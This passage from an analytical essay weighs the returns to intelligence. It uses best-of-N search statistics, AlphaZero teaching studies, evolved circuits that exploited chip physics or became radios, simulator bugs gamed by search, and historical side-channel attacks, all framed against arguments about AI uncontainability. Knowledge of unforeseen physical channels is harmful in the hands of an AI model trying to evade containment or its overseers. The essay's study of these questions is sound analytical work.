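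Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, but one went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while another went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

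Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four people. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores that change by whole puzzles, with this mix of rises and falls, imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain is still probably above zero, but its size is very uncertain. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the first round may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. The researchers compared the AI students with a group that learned from random AlphaZero positions, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters. A correct answer also required only choosing AlphaZero's move, which a player can do without fully understanding the plan behind it.

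The experiment gives little evidence about whether some of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond people, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another AI had already learned. The 97.6% figure also doesn't estimate how many ideas people could never grasp, because many discarded concepts may have been familiar or may have applied to only one position.

Chess may also be an unusually easy case. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations AlphaZero developed on its own, which probably makes its newer ideas easier to teach. However, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of a different grandmaster-level network encoded human concepts such as control of the centre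 with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. Those deeper layers evidently represent positions in less familiar ways, though people might still be able to learn the ideas involved.

Moreover, the grandmasters already knew the rules of chess and had missed some of their consequences, whereas the medieval reader was missing facts about physics. Success in chess therefore doesn't show that people could quickly learn a strategy based on undiscovered laws.

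### The kind of strategy that high returns require

The argument for high returns requires smarter agents to find strategies much better than the best ones people know, but people could still be able to understand those strategies. If an AI finds a way to make steel at half the cost, the saving is the same whether engineers understand the method immediately, after a month of lessons or never. Strategies that people had overlooked would be enough, provided they were valuable and numerous.

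Deutsch's universality claim could therefore be true even if the returns to intelligence were very high. The claim is about which thoughts a mind could eventually have, while the returns depend on how much an agent gains by having them sooner or more often. Deutsch expects people to keep up with AGIs by using technology to gain speed and memory, but that would itself raise their cognitive ability.

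When an agent needs people's permission, how much it gains from finding a better strategy depends on whether they can recognise that the strategy is good. A medieval lord would probably refuse to pay for an air conditioner after seeing only a blueprint, so an adviser who could offer nothing else would gain little from knowing how to design one. A small working model would mostly solve this problem. If people could neither easily test a plan nor undo it, they would have to choose between forgoing its benefit and trusting the agent's judgement.

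## How the spread of option values sets the returns to search

Suppose an agent samples N options at random, learns exactly what each is worth, and keeps the best. The gain from sampling more depends on the distribution of values, especially on how common very good options are.

In a uniform distribution, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and none can exceed 1. In a normal distribution, the bell curve, most values are near the average and extreme ones are very rare. In an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls by the same factor each time the value rises by a fixed amount. In a Pareto distribution, often used to describe wealth and city sizes, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−a). With a = 2, options at least ten times as good are a hundred times as rare.

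| Distribution of values | Expected best of N options | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from 0 to 1 | N/(N + 1) | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.1% |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | roughly √(2 ln N) | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.5-fold |
| Exponential, with a mean of 1 | roughly ln N | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.9-fold |
| Pareto, with a = 2 and a minimum of 1 | proportional to N^(1/a), for a above 1 | 56 | 1,772 | 32-fold |

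The formulas for the normal and exponential cases are approximations. In the normal case, √(2 ln N) gives 3.7 and 5.3 instead of the correct 3.2 and 4.9.

When option values are uniformly distributed, the first thousand samples already capture 99.9% of the possible value, so searching a thousand times as much gains almost nothing. This is true no matter how many options the domain holds, which means a huge space of options is not enough for high returns.

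A theorem in Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) helps explain the differences. After N draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/N. New records are therefore equally frequent in all four cases, and an agent going from a thousand samples to a million should expect about seven. In the exponential case, each record beats the last by 1 on average, which takes the best from 7.5 to 14.4. In the Pareto case, each record typically multiplies the best by about 1.65, so seven records produce the 32-fold rise.

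The exponential case gives logarithmic returns, as in Yudkowsky's imagined scenario where millions of copies of John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. But if the values followed the Pareto distribution above, the best option found by a million copies would be about a thousand times as good as the best found by one.

### Combining ingredients

Many new ideas are combinations of old ones. If each of n ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, there are 2^n recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and ten more raise that to 1,048,576.

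If recipe values follow an exponential distribution, the best of the 2^n recipes possible with n ingredients is worth roughly n ln 2, or about 0.7n. Its value grows logarithmically with the number of recipes, and therefore linearly with the number of ingredients. If recipe values are normally distributed, the best value grows with √n. With the Pareto distribution above, it doubles each time two ingredients are added.

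Jones uses this result to explain economic growth. The economist Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that if the number of ideas people try grows exponentially, steady exponential growth in productivity requires a Pareto tail. Jones shows that if the number of ingredients grows exponentially instead, the much thinner tails of normal and exponential distributions are enough.

However, someone has to find out which recipes are good. Jones recounts that when the economist Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) argued that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn abundant potential ideas into usable ones, not their ability to generate potential ideas.

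The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates Weitzman's argument by starting with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, they add 49 ideas, and the larger stock makes 6,076 new pairs to test. A few rounds later, there are 153 million untested pairs. At $1 million per test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests. Beyond that point, the testing budget limits how fast new ideas are found, and having more ideas to combine makes no difference.

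The same problem affects the linear returns in Jones's model. Searching all the recipes from twenty ingredients takes about a thousand times as many tests as searching those from ten, so returns still grow only logarithmically with the number of tests. According to the essay, growth in Jones's economy would slow down if exploring each combination used real resources.

Jones replies that perhaps only the truly good ideas take long to evaluate. People can dismiss chicken ice cream at once, and chess grandmasters quickly sort through an enormous number of possible lines. This is plausible, but growth in the model then depends on good judgement, and the model doesn't explain where that judgement comes from.

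### Smooth and rugged landscapes

Judgement can help only if the options follow some pattern. Jones treats the value of each recipe as an independent draw, even when two recipes share nearly all their ingredients. Taken literally, this assumption would make it impossible to learn about one recipe from another. He leaves correlated recipes to future research.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model makes it possible to vary how closely similar options resemble each other. An option consists of n components, each of which is in one of two states. Each component contributes something to the total value, and its contribution depends on its own state and the states of k others. The model assigns these contributions at random. (Kauffman wrote the two numbers as capitals, hence the name.)

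Suppose there are 20 components, each with two possible states. If k is 0, one state of each component is better regardless of the rest. An agent can start anywhere, change one component at a time and keep the changes that help. After trying 20 changes, one for each component, it has found the best of more than a million options.

If k is 19, changing any component alters all 20 contributions, so similar options are no closer in value than dissimilar ones. An option is a local peak if no single change improves it. Each option has 20 neighbours and a 1 in 21 chance of being better than all of them, so there are about 50,000 local peaks on average. An agent that accepts only improvements gets stuck on one of them, probably far below the highest.

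Extra intelligence adds little when k is at either extreme. When k is 0, a simple procedure finds the best option. When k is 19, an agent that knows nothing about the landscape except the values it has tested can do no better than sample at random. In between, an agent can learn which components affect each other and change them together. Most real technologies are probably in this middle range, since engineers can improve many parts of a machine separately but not all of them. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds the highest peak in every landscape in this range.

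### What better judgement is worth

Suppose an agent can think of a million options but build only one, and that the options' true values and the agent's estimates are both normally distributed with correlation r. The option that looks best will, on average, be worth r × 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.5, that is about 2.4, and an agent choosing at random would have to build about 80 options and keep the best to do as well. If r is 0.9, it is about 4.4, and the random agent would have to build nearly 100,000.

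In this example, better judgement therefore cuts the number of tests by a factor of more than a thousand but less than doubles the value of the result. The saving matters a great deal if each test is a clinical trial, but much less if tests are nearly free. Even with perfect judgement, the agent would get only 4.9 from these million options.

A smarter agent may also think of different options. If its ideas vary twice as widely in value as a rival's, the best of a thousand will be worth about 6.5 of the rival's standard deviations, which is more than the rival can expect from the best of a million of its own.

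Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI as a way to predict which combinations of existing knowledge are valuable, in fields such as drug discovery and materials science. They think it could speed up discovery but, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, doubt that it can keep up forever, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any machine to search efficiently. The essay gives the example of 266 ideas, which have about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

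The number of options alone does not determine how hard a search is. In an NK landscape with 266 components and a k of 0, meaning the components don't interact, an agent needs only 266 changes to find the best of those 10^80 options. Interactions between components make a search hard, so the objection is strongest where people and machines can find few regularities to exploit.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

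An agent that relies on estimates will tend to overrate the option it chooses, because an option can look best either because it is good or because its estimate is too high by luck. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, quoted on the EA Forum, three options are all worth zero. If the estimates are unbiased and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option will appear to be worth 0.85 on average. With a million such options, it would appear to be worth 4.9.

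The agent that chose from a million options with a correlation of 0.5 would also be disappointed. If its estimates were unbiased and it took them at face value, it would expect about 9.7 standard deviations and get 2.4. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that the curse means the naive estimate of the option's value was too high, not that the choice was bad. No other option looked more promising. But an agent that gave up a reliable option worth 5 standard deviations for this one would end up worse off.

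The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, moving unreliable estimates further. Suppose the average option is worth zero. A familiar option appears to be worth 3, and the agent should discount its estimate by 10%. An unfamiliar option appears to be worth 6, but its estimate is so noisy that the agent should discount it by 75%. The adjusted values are 2.7 and 1.5, so the familiar option is the better choice. People usually know least about options that nobody has tried, so an agent looking for such options needs this correction most.

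The optimizer's curse is weaker when options differ a lot. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed an error in their simulated figures but still found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. In a domain with a few outstanding options, then, the best options are worth more to an agent, and estimation errors are less likely to hide them.

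### What intelligence has to wait for

Testing an option can settle how good it is, but tests take time. The speed of the outside world is the first of five factors that Amodei thinks limit the returns to intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a project takes ten years and nine of them are spent waiting for experiments, thinking infinitely fast saves only one year. To save more, the agent has to find a way to run fewer experiments or run them faster.

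The second factor is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The other factors are the intrinsic complexity of some systems, including chaotic ones; human constraints, such as laws and reluctance to change habits; and the laws of physics.

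Amodei expects most of these limits, except the laws of physics, to loosen with time. Researchers might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or improve the system of clinical trials. The returns to intelligence could therefore be low over a month but high over ten years.

### The record of research

Studies of real research give some indication of which distribution technology resembles. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity, measured as growth divided by the effective number of researchers, was falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

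Thin-tailed and Pareto-distributed values would both produce this finding. With a Pareto distribution and a = 2, each doubling of the best value takes four times as many samples in total, so percentage growth from a fixed number of researchers would keep slowing. The finding does count against an even heavier tail, which Jones calls log-Pareto, where a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth.

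The fall in productivity also depends on measuring growth in percentages. Over four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, a roughly million-fold improvement, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding far more transistors per chip than their predecessors had. Whether that counts as a high return depends on what the extra transistors are worth. Bloom and colleagues also measured the effect of employing more researchers, which is only indirect evidence about the effect of smarter ones.

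The number of new ideas is a better test of the tail. If values follow a Pareto distribution, each improvement is large in proportion to what came before, so a constant flow of improvements can sustain exponential growth. With thin tails, improvements become proportionally smaller, so the flow has to keep growing to sustain the same growth. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the Pareto case. But by 2019 the US was granting 390,000 patents a year, including those to foreign inventors.

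Changes in patent law may explain part of that rise, so Jones also looked at "breakthrough" patents, which are unlike earlier patents but related to later ones. The number per year grew more than 20-fold over the 20th century, although it was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980. Jones concludes that thin tails fit the evidence better, but acknowledges that none of the measures is perfect. If he is right, blind search has low returns across technology as a whole, though particular fields could still have heavy tails.

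Later work has not settled the matter. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews the findings of Bloom and colleagues alongside other evidence on research productivity and concludes that innovation mostly gets harder. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, leaves open whether recombining old ideas sustains progress or crowds out fundamentally new ones.

Biology may be one of the fields with a heavier tail. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people often make several of them, small and neglected projects often succeed, and many discoveries could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune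 system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

These are good reasons to think that skill matters, but they are weaker support for a tenfold speed-up. Researchers who have made one discovery also attract money and talented colleagues, which makes a second more likely. And it is much easier to see now that CRISPR was worth pursuing than it was when CRISPR was one of thousands of poorly understood features of bacteria.

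## Physical effects found by automated search

Human research revealed some overlooked possibilities, such as using CRISPR to edit genes. Automated searches have found others, and these are unusually easy to study because the engineers know what they modelled and can take the result apart to see what it used instead.

Most of the early searches used evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random designs, scores each one, and produces the next generation by combining and randomly changing the better ones. None of these steps requires understanding why a design works.

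### A circuit that used the chip's physics

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known case. Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran an evolutionary algorithm directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits software can rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

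This would be trivial with a clock or a few timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. The search could use only a 10-by-10 corner of cells on the chip. Each cell responds within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, about 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that set what the 100 cells computed and how they connected to their neighbours. The program loaded 50 designs onto the chip in turn, played each one ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between them. The best design passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of the current designs, with two or three random bit changes each, and high-scoring designs were more likely to be parents.

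None of the first 50 designs could do the task. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 650 it had begun to respond differently to each tone, and after about 4,100 generations it made no visible errors. The scoring had to reward tiny improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. The full run of 5,000 generations took about 250,000 trials of five seconds each, or two to three weeks.

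The chip's makers had modelled each cell as a logic gate that is either on or off. Real gates consist of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Engineers follow rules, such as making every part wait for a shared clock, so that they can ignore behaviour between on and off. The search did not impose these rules, and halfway through the run the circuit's output had waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

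To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs at constant values and watched for errors. The working circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit did worse without them. Holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit, although that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

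Later work explained part of this. The unconnected cells lie next to signal paths where small changes in timing matter, and a simulation that varied the delays on those paths produced similar errors. The main timing mechanism was harder to explain. The circuit responds to the length of each pulse, but it is completely inactive during the pulse and settles on the right answer within 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ends. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips could do this. The best guess was that stray capacitance, an unintended ability of nearby conductors to store charge, slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

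The gain from the search is hard to estimate. Thompson thought a human designer under the same restrictions would have needed considerably more silicon, but he had no human design to compare. The restrictions were also artificial, since an engineer who wanted a tone detector would add a clock. The circuit is good evidence that the chip could be used in ways its makers had not considered, but it is not good evidence that those ways were very useful.

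### The same circuit in other conditions

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. But Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the range of temperatures the chip had experienced during the run, about five degrees either side of 31°C. At 43°C, the output for the higher tone was wrong a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5°C the same thing happened with the lower tone.

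Thompson also loaded the final designs onto a different part of the same chip. The best one scored about 7% lower there, but another design from the same generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model.

Chips of the same model vary more than their digital behaviour suggests. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-made oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, onto four modern FPGAs of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. A circuit that relies on precise delays might therefore need retuning for every chip. Following digital design rules leaves some of the silicon's capabilities unused, but it allows the same design to work on millions of chips.

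As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every design on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only robust designs would score well, and he later built equipment to do this. Research on evolving circuits in FPGAs slowed soon afterwards. Whitley and colleagues blame this mainly on the manufacturer, which discontinued the only suitable chip with a publicly documented configuration format. They revived the method after other engineers had reverse-engineered a newer chip. Their search produced an oscillator within 100 generations, though its frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz.

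### A search for an oscillator that produced a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a stranger result. Layzell had built a board on which programmable switches could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell left capacitors out.

Random networks of transistors rarely oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone would have given the search no starting point. Layzell therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

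Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of each measurement to look like the output of an oscillator. The circuits used the circuit board's metal tracks, connected to an open switch, as an aerial. Layzell had not meant the search to use either the tracks or the switch as a component.

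Layzell's radios failed as oscillators, and they scored well only because the test was short and rewarded noise. But they show that ordinary electronics can become a receiver without anyone intending it. The radio in Arbital's list of ways to win at chess would also have to transmit a signal that another device accepts. That is much harder, and these circuits did not do it.

The genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings too. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. These worked again when the program reloaded them, with the iron on or off, but only if it set the switches in the original order. Some circuits from earlier experiments had used the measuring oscilloscope as a path to ground and failed without it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed an oscillator's frequency by up to 30%.

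Bird and Layzell could explain how the radios worked, but not exactly how the oscillators did. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected to find did not oscillate. They argue that no practical simulation could have produced the radio, because the programmer decides in advance which parts of the environment to include, and nobody simulating an oscillator would think to include the computer on the next desk.

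### What a more intelligent searcher would have added

The programs that produced these circuits contained no knowledge of electronics. They fit Yudkowsky's description of a searcher that is less competent than people overall but looks where people don't. The experiments are therefore more direct evidence that physical domains are rich than that returns to intelligence are high.

A smarter agent might have found the tone detector in far fewer than 250,000 trials, but reasoning alone may not have been enough. According to Thompson, designing such a circuit on paper would mean solving equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Even specialists who had the finished circuit could not fully explain it. If the useful property differs from chip to chip, any agent would have to measure the particular chip. Neither Thompson nor Layzell compared more capable searchers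 with less capable ones, so their results don't show how much intelligence would have helped.

### Simulator bugs and tricks that worked

Testing physical devices is slow, so most researchers run their searches in simulations. Lehman and colleagues catalogue many cases in which the search found a flaw in the simulation but nothing useful about the world. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The search almost immediately found solutions that scored as near-perfect. These solutions applied forces that would have damaged a real aircraft. The forces were so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the plane or pilot.

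Another search looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists' energy model did not rule this out. After they corrected it, the search found another way to violate physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

One lens design in the catalogue obeyed the laws of optics, met the formal specification and performed twice as well as the best solutions in an earlier paper, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The designers hadn't specified a limit on thickness because the requirement was so obvious.

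Some tricks did work in the setting that mattered. In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by playing on extremely distant squares. The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The move was legal, but on paper it would have been a wasted turn. The example is small, but it shows that a game running on a physical machine offers more options than its rules describe.

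Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for real two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. In the textbook solution, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, which steers the robot towards the light. Many of the evolved robots spun towards it in loops instead. Unlike the evolved circuits, this unexpected solution was more robust than the conventional one: it kept working at speeds where the textbook method failed, tolerated differences between individual robots, and got stuck in corners less often. The researchers found that the search favoured spinning because a wide range of settings produces a useful version of it, whereas the textbook solution needs a delicate balance.

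The catalogue shows that such things can happen, but not how often, because it doesn't count the searches that produced nothing surprising. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose searches had produced only the expected results had nothing to send in. There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers usually treat surprising results as bugs, fix them and leave them out of their papers. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to measure how often they are surprised.

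### New designs for gravitational-wave detectors

The gains are easier to measure in newer work, where researchers start from a strong human design. LIGO's two observatories in the United States detect gravitational waves by splitting laser light between two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the difference in their lengths by less than the width of a proton. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, people have explored only about ten fundamentally different layouts for such detectors in 60 years.

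In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to search for new gravitational wave detector designs. They simulated a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam of light in two. A fully transparent mirror is equivalent to no mirror, so the program could change the whole layout by gradually adjusting numbers such as each mirror's transparency. Grids of different sizes had up to 187, 310 or 463 adjustable numbers. Urania improved about a thousand designs at a time, favoured the better ones, and removed parts that made no difference. The search used roughly 1.5 million hours of processor time, or about 170 years on a single processor.

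The researchers compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. To make the comparison fair, they first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over the original Voyager | Over the tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 9.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
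| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0-fold | 5.3-fold |

The search's designs would have looked much more impressive if compared only with the original Voyager, especially at low frequencies. Comparing them with the tuned Voyager is the better way to measure what a new layout adds.

These gains are the maximums. On average, the best supernova design improved sensitivity by a factor of 1.6, and the best neutron-star design by a factor of 4.1. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect events 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it covers about 69 times the volume and should detect about that many times more events. However, the physicists could simplify the neutron-star design enough to understand it only by giving up half its sensitivity. If the loss were the same at all the relevant frequencies, the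 simplified design would increase the volume about ninefold.

All the gains come from simulations, and the main comparisons leave out thermal noise, the jitter caused by heat in the mirrors. Some simplified designs had unacceptably high thermal noise, so Krenn and colleagues had to redesign them with longer cavities. The all-purpose design would also need better mirror coatings to achieve its full improvement at low frequencies. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, the reflectivity of some beam splitters would have to be accurate to within about 0.1%, although other parts could be off by 10%.

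Urania also exploited loopholes. When the researchers measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, it produced detectors that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and poor in between. They prevented this by checking 100 frequencies across each range. The evolved radio failed in a similar way, because it did well only under the conditions of the test.

The physicists have since worked out how several of the designs work. In the supernova design, light pushes on mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, and their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding comparatively little noise. Krenn and colleagues recognised this as a new version of the optical spring, a known effect. Another design sends the light through an extra three-kilometre ring before it reaches the detector. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that it took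 months to understand why this helped. The design was probably using a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

Rana Adhikari, one of the physicists behind Urania, told the magazine that these ideas would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start. The gains in the table are much larger, but they are the best improvements over a future detector, not an existing one, and they leave out several sources of noise. Even 10% is a lot for an instrument that thousands of experts have spent 40 years refining.

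The detector designs are therefore better evidence of valuable overlooked options than the evolved circuits are. They involve no undiscovered physics, because Urania could use only effects that people had already programmed into the simulator. People had missed these layouts because there are so many possible combinations. The designs are evidence of what extra search can gain, but they show less about intelligence, because Urania follows mathematical rules for improving a score and does not reason about optics. Its progress came in sudden jumps separated by long periods with almost no improvement, so a short search could easily have misled people about how much was left to find.

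At least one experiment designed in this way has worked outside a simulator. Krenn's group used related software to look for a way to entangle two particles of light that had never met, so that they would share a single quantum state. Physicists had known one method since 1993. The software proposed a simpler arrangement that borrowed from a different area of optics, and Krenn at first thought it must be wrong. A mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and according to Quanta Magazine, a team in China confirmed this in December 2024 by building it.

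Krenn and colleagues expect the approach to succeed wherever there is an enormous space of designs, a clear goal, and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. The detector search was limited mainly by the simulator's speed. In the follow-up *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) showed that neural networks can do much of the slow simulator's work. A faster simulator allows a longer search, but the search could also exploit errors in the network's predictions, so researchers would still have to check the winning designs against the full physics.

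## Physical effects found by security attackers

Computer security is another good place to look for options that designers overlooked. The designers of a secure system usually have a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can see and do. Attackers can gain money or a reputation by finding what it leaves out, and other people can verify an attack by repeating it. Attackers have repeatedly found physical effects that broke the designers' assumptions. If the threat models had listed everything that mattered, attackers would have found only mistakes in carrying out the designs.

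### Timing and power use

RSA, an encryption method published in 1977, relies on a secret key. Analysts usually assumed that attackers could see messages but nothing of the calculation. But the calculation takes slightly longer for some combinations of key and message than for others. Eighteen years after RSA was published, the cryptographer Paul Kocher warned in *Announce* (1995), a post to a mailing list, that these differences could reveal secret keys and that quite a few existing products were potentially at risk.

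In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Kocher showed that timing could reveal an entire key. People already knew that timing could leak something, but Kocher noted that intuition would suggest a small leak, such as how many of the key's binary digits are 1s. On a PC of the time, one multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds and typically varied by only 1%, yet 250 timings were enough to tell a correct guess about a small piece of the key from an incorrect one in 88% of trials. In 2003, researchers at Stanford used timing to recover a web server's key over a local network.

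Random delays are a weak defence, because attackers can average them out. In Kocher's example, a system's timings vary by 10 milliseconds and reveal the key after 1,000 measurements. Adding random delays that vary by one second raises the number of measurements needed to about 10 million. Blinding works better, because the computer disguises each message with a secret random number before the calculation and removes the disguise afterwards, so attackers don't know which numbers it is working on.

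A computer could also finish early and wait, so that every calculation appears to take the same time, but Kocher warned that its power use might still change when it finished. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun observed that designers often assumed a closed, reliable computing environment, whereas real chips leak information about what they process. Transistors draw current as they switch, so a chip's power use depends slightly on its data. Kocher (1998) had already announced that he and his colleagues had tried an attack using power measurements on a large number of smartcards, the kind of chip card banks had been issuing since the 1980s, and that every one was vulnerable.

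### Sound and stray radiation

Timing and power attacks usually need some connection to the device, but devices also affect the air and the electromagnetic field around them. During the Second World War, an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope across the room spiked whenever an encrypting teleprinter was working, and the spikes revealed the unencrypted message. According to a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, Bell's engineers then recovered about 75% of a test message from a building across the street.

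The general public learned of the danger in 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that cheap equipment could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. Intelligence agencies had by then known about this kind of leak for four decades, while most computer owners assumed that nobody could read a screen without seeing it.

Sound has a similar history. In 1956 British intelligence listened to a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London to help work out its settings. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered RSA keys from the faint noise that laptops' power circuits make. They needed less than an hour of sound, recorded with a phone beside the laptop or a better microphone four metres away. By then, people had been using RSA on personal computers for more than 20 years.

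### Memory cells and discarded work

Programmers assume that reading one location in memory leaves all the others unchanged. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that this was false for 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including all those made in 2012 or 2013. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and manufacturers had packed the cells so closely that repeatedly accessing one row could drain charge from its neighbours and flip their bits. The oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010, so this effect, called Rowhammer, had been available to attackers for about four years. In 2015 Google researchers used it to give an ordinary program control of a whole computer.

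Unlike the leaks from timing, power and sound, Rowhammer changes data, and it became possible only when memory cells became small enough. Better hardware can therefore add options for attackers as well as remove them.

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in January 2018, exploit a way that modern processors save time. A processor often starts on instructions before determining whether they should run, and discards the results if they should not have. Designers assumed that programs could not detect this discarded work, but it leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker's program can time later operations to work out what is in the cache, and from that infer secrets it has no permission to read. Meltdown potentially affected nearly every Intel processor since 1995, and Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. The effect had been present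 in widely used chips for more than 20 years before several teams discovered it independently within months of each other.

These discoveries are good evidence that computers are rich domains in Yudkowsky's strict sense, because people who knew the designs in detail were wrong about what those designs ruled out. They are weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen the options, because Kocher's 1996 paper had already mentioned cache behaviour, power use and electromagnetic radiation as possible sources of leaks. Security experts understood each attack soon after its publication, so none of the attacks is an example of strong uncontainability.

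### Hardware findings of 2025 and 2026

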